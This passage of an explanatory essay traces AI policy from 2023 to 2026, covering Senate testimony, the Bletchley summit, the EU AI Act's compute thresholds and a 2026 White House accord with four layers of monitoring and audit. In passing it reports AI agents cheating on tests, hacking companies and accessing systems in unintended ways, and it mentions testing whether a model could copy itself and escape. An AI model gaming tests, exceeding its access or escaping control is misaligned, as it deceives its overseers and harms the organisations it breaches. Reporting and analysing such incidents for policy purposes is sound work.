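None of the four statements gives human-like talk as its reason. Such talk may still have influenced the people who signed, since campaigners choose the arguments they expect to persuade others. But anyone who wants to rebut the statements has to argue about what AI systems can do, because showing that chatbots have no minds wouldn't be enough.

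### A senator's voice

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches. In this case an imitation of human speech did directly shape the discussion, but Blumenthal used it to warn about deception, as Dennett did.

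Altman told the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said people easily confuse the two. He proposed an agency that would license models above a certain level of ability and could revoke licences. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Gary Marcus, who also testified, wanted safety reviews before release, like those for medicines.

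Senator Blumenthal then quoted Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence. Altman had meant extinction, but Blumenthal said he may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own biggest nightmare. The exchange shows how legislators can respond to a warning about AGI by discussing a different risk.

Congress didn't create the agency. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used an existing law to make companies report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

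### Bletchley

The British government acted more quickly. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, and the phrase "existential threats" appeared in the official account of the meeting. On 7 June he announced a summit on AI safety, which took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models. The signatories warned that these models' most significant abilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They committed to cooperation and research, but not to binding limits. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models, and Bengio took charge of an international scientific report on AI safety.

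Of all the government responses, the Bletchley summit is the most clearly connected to fear of advanced AI. Its declaration also covers bias, privacy and deceptive content, but it singles out what the most capable models might do. The prime minister would probably not have spent two days on the subject if ChatGPT had not been popular, but the company heads who visited him in May talked about what future models would be able to do.

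Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This gives some support to critics who say severe risks can draw an organisation's attention away from present harms, even if newspaper readers can worry about both.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

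The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use. Software for choosing job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. This approach doesn't work well for a model that can do both.

EU legislators were considering rules for general-purpose AI systems before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute asked the EU to cover these systems, and the member states discussed the idea during 2022. On 6 December 2022 they agreed on a draft that included them. ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, too recently to have been the cause. The European Parliament's version came in June 2023, when ChatGPT was widely known, and contained much more detailed duties for the developers of large models. ChatGPT seems to have made the rules stronger and more urgent.

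The final law defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

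A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × adjustable values × training tokens

Take two invented models, both trained on 15 trillion tokens, one with 70 billion adjustable values and the other with 400 billion:

smaller model: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

larger model: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The presumption applies only to the larger model, because only that model crosses the threshold. This would be true even if the smaller model were a charming companion that many users took for a friend and the larger one answered in the style of a reference book. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can add a model below it.

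Lobbying nearly removed the binding duties. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and a former French digital minister was advising Mistral. Negotiators kept the duties in the deal they reached on 9 December. OpenAI had also lobbied. In 2022 it told EU officials that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk in themselves, *TIME* reported in June 2023.

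### The White House accord

In the United States, the agent incidents of 2026 led to voluntary commitments. The president had already ordered a voluntary scheme in June for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six executives: Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

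Each company promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use;
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board to oversee the rest.

The first layer shows most clearly what worried the government. Companies must watch for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That wording closely describes what had happened at Hugging Face. None of the four layers concerns chatbots that seem human.

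The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different tests. The accord's text says it may later "make sense to codify these steps", but Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

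An executive order issued the same day required federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a definition within 60 days. Campaigners had spent a year asking for a ban on superintelligence. Under the new usage, the term could cover even the chatbot that another order added to a government website that day. The change doesn't affect anyone's safety, but it will make public debate about superintelligence harder to follow.

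On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, by the beginning of February 2027. Its members met the companies on 3 December, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the dates they agreed. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then. As of early December, the accord had produced a timetable, but it was too soon to judge the audits.

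### What campaigners asked for and what they got

| Request | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A six-month pause in training beyond GPT-4 | No major government ordered one |
| A US agency to license powerful models | Congress didn't create one |
| Tracking of very large training runs | EU duties above 10²⁵ operations; a US reporting rule that lasted about 15 months |
| Independent audits | Voluntary in the United States, with auditors due by the end of the year |
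| A prohibition on superintelligence | No major government adopted one |
| Tools for slowing AI development | Not among the accord's four layers |

Governments mostly adopted the requests that let companies keep building, such as those for documentation, testing and audits. They rejected or ignored those that would have stopped a company from building something. Officials who took the risks seriously but also wanted the economic benefits would probably make similar choices, so the table doesn't show that the warnings failed to convince them.

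Some states have gone further than Congress. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Other causes

Mass use is the explanation most closely connected to human-like talk. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to outside programmers since 2020, and by 2022 it was selling access to models similar to the one behind ChatGPT, but politicians paid little attention. OpenAI then put such a model into a free chat window, and the public took it up almost at once. The model had become somewhat better, but the bigger change was that anybody could now talk to it.

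This is good evidence that ChatGPT's conversational format helped to put AI on the political agenda. The format made the model easy to use, and people used it for tasks, such as homework and letters, in ways that worried teachers and employers. Users did not have to believe that ChatGPT had a mind for this to happen. It also mattered that ChatGPT was free, and a free system that wrote essays without conversing might have alarmed schools nearly as much.

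Competition with China pushed American policy in the opposite direction from the warnings. The rivalry predates ChatGPT, since the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It gives officials a continuing reason to refuse a pause that China might not observe. The job of the Super Intelligence Force, for example, includes ensuring that America "continues to lead the World". "Pacing the Frontier" accepted that no country would want to slow down alone, so it asked for an international effort.

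Fear of a rival can also increase support for rules, if officials think an unreliable system would help an enemy. Still, the competition has most obviously favoured measures that cause little delay. Lobbying by companies has had a similar effect in Brussels and in California, where the governor vetoed SB 1047.

By 2026 politicians were citing what AI agents had done. On 3 September the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called the reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). A month earlier Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, had backed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, saying the incidents showed a need for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing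 the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Eight weeks later the White House responded to the same kind of incident with an accord that courts cannot enforce.
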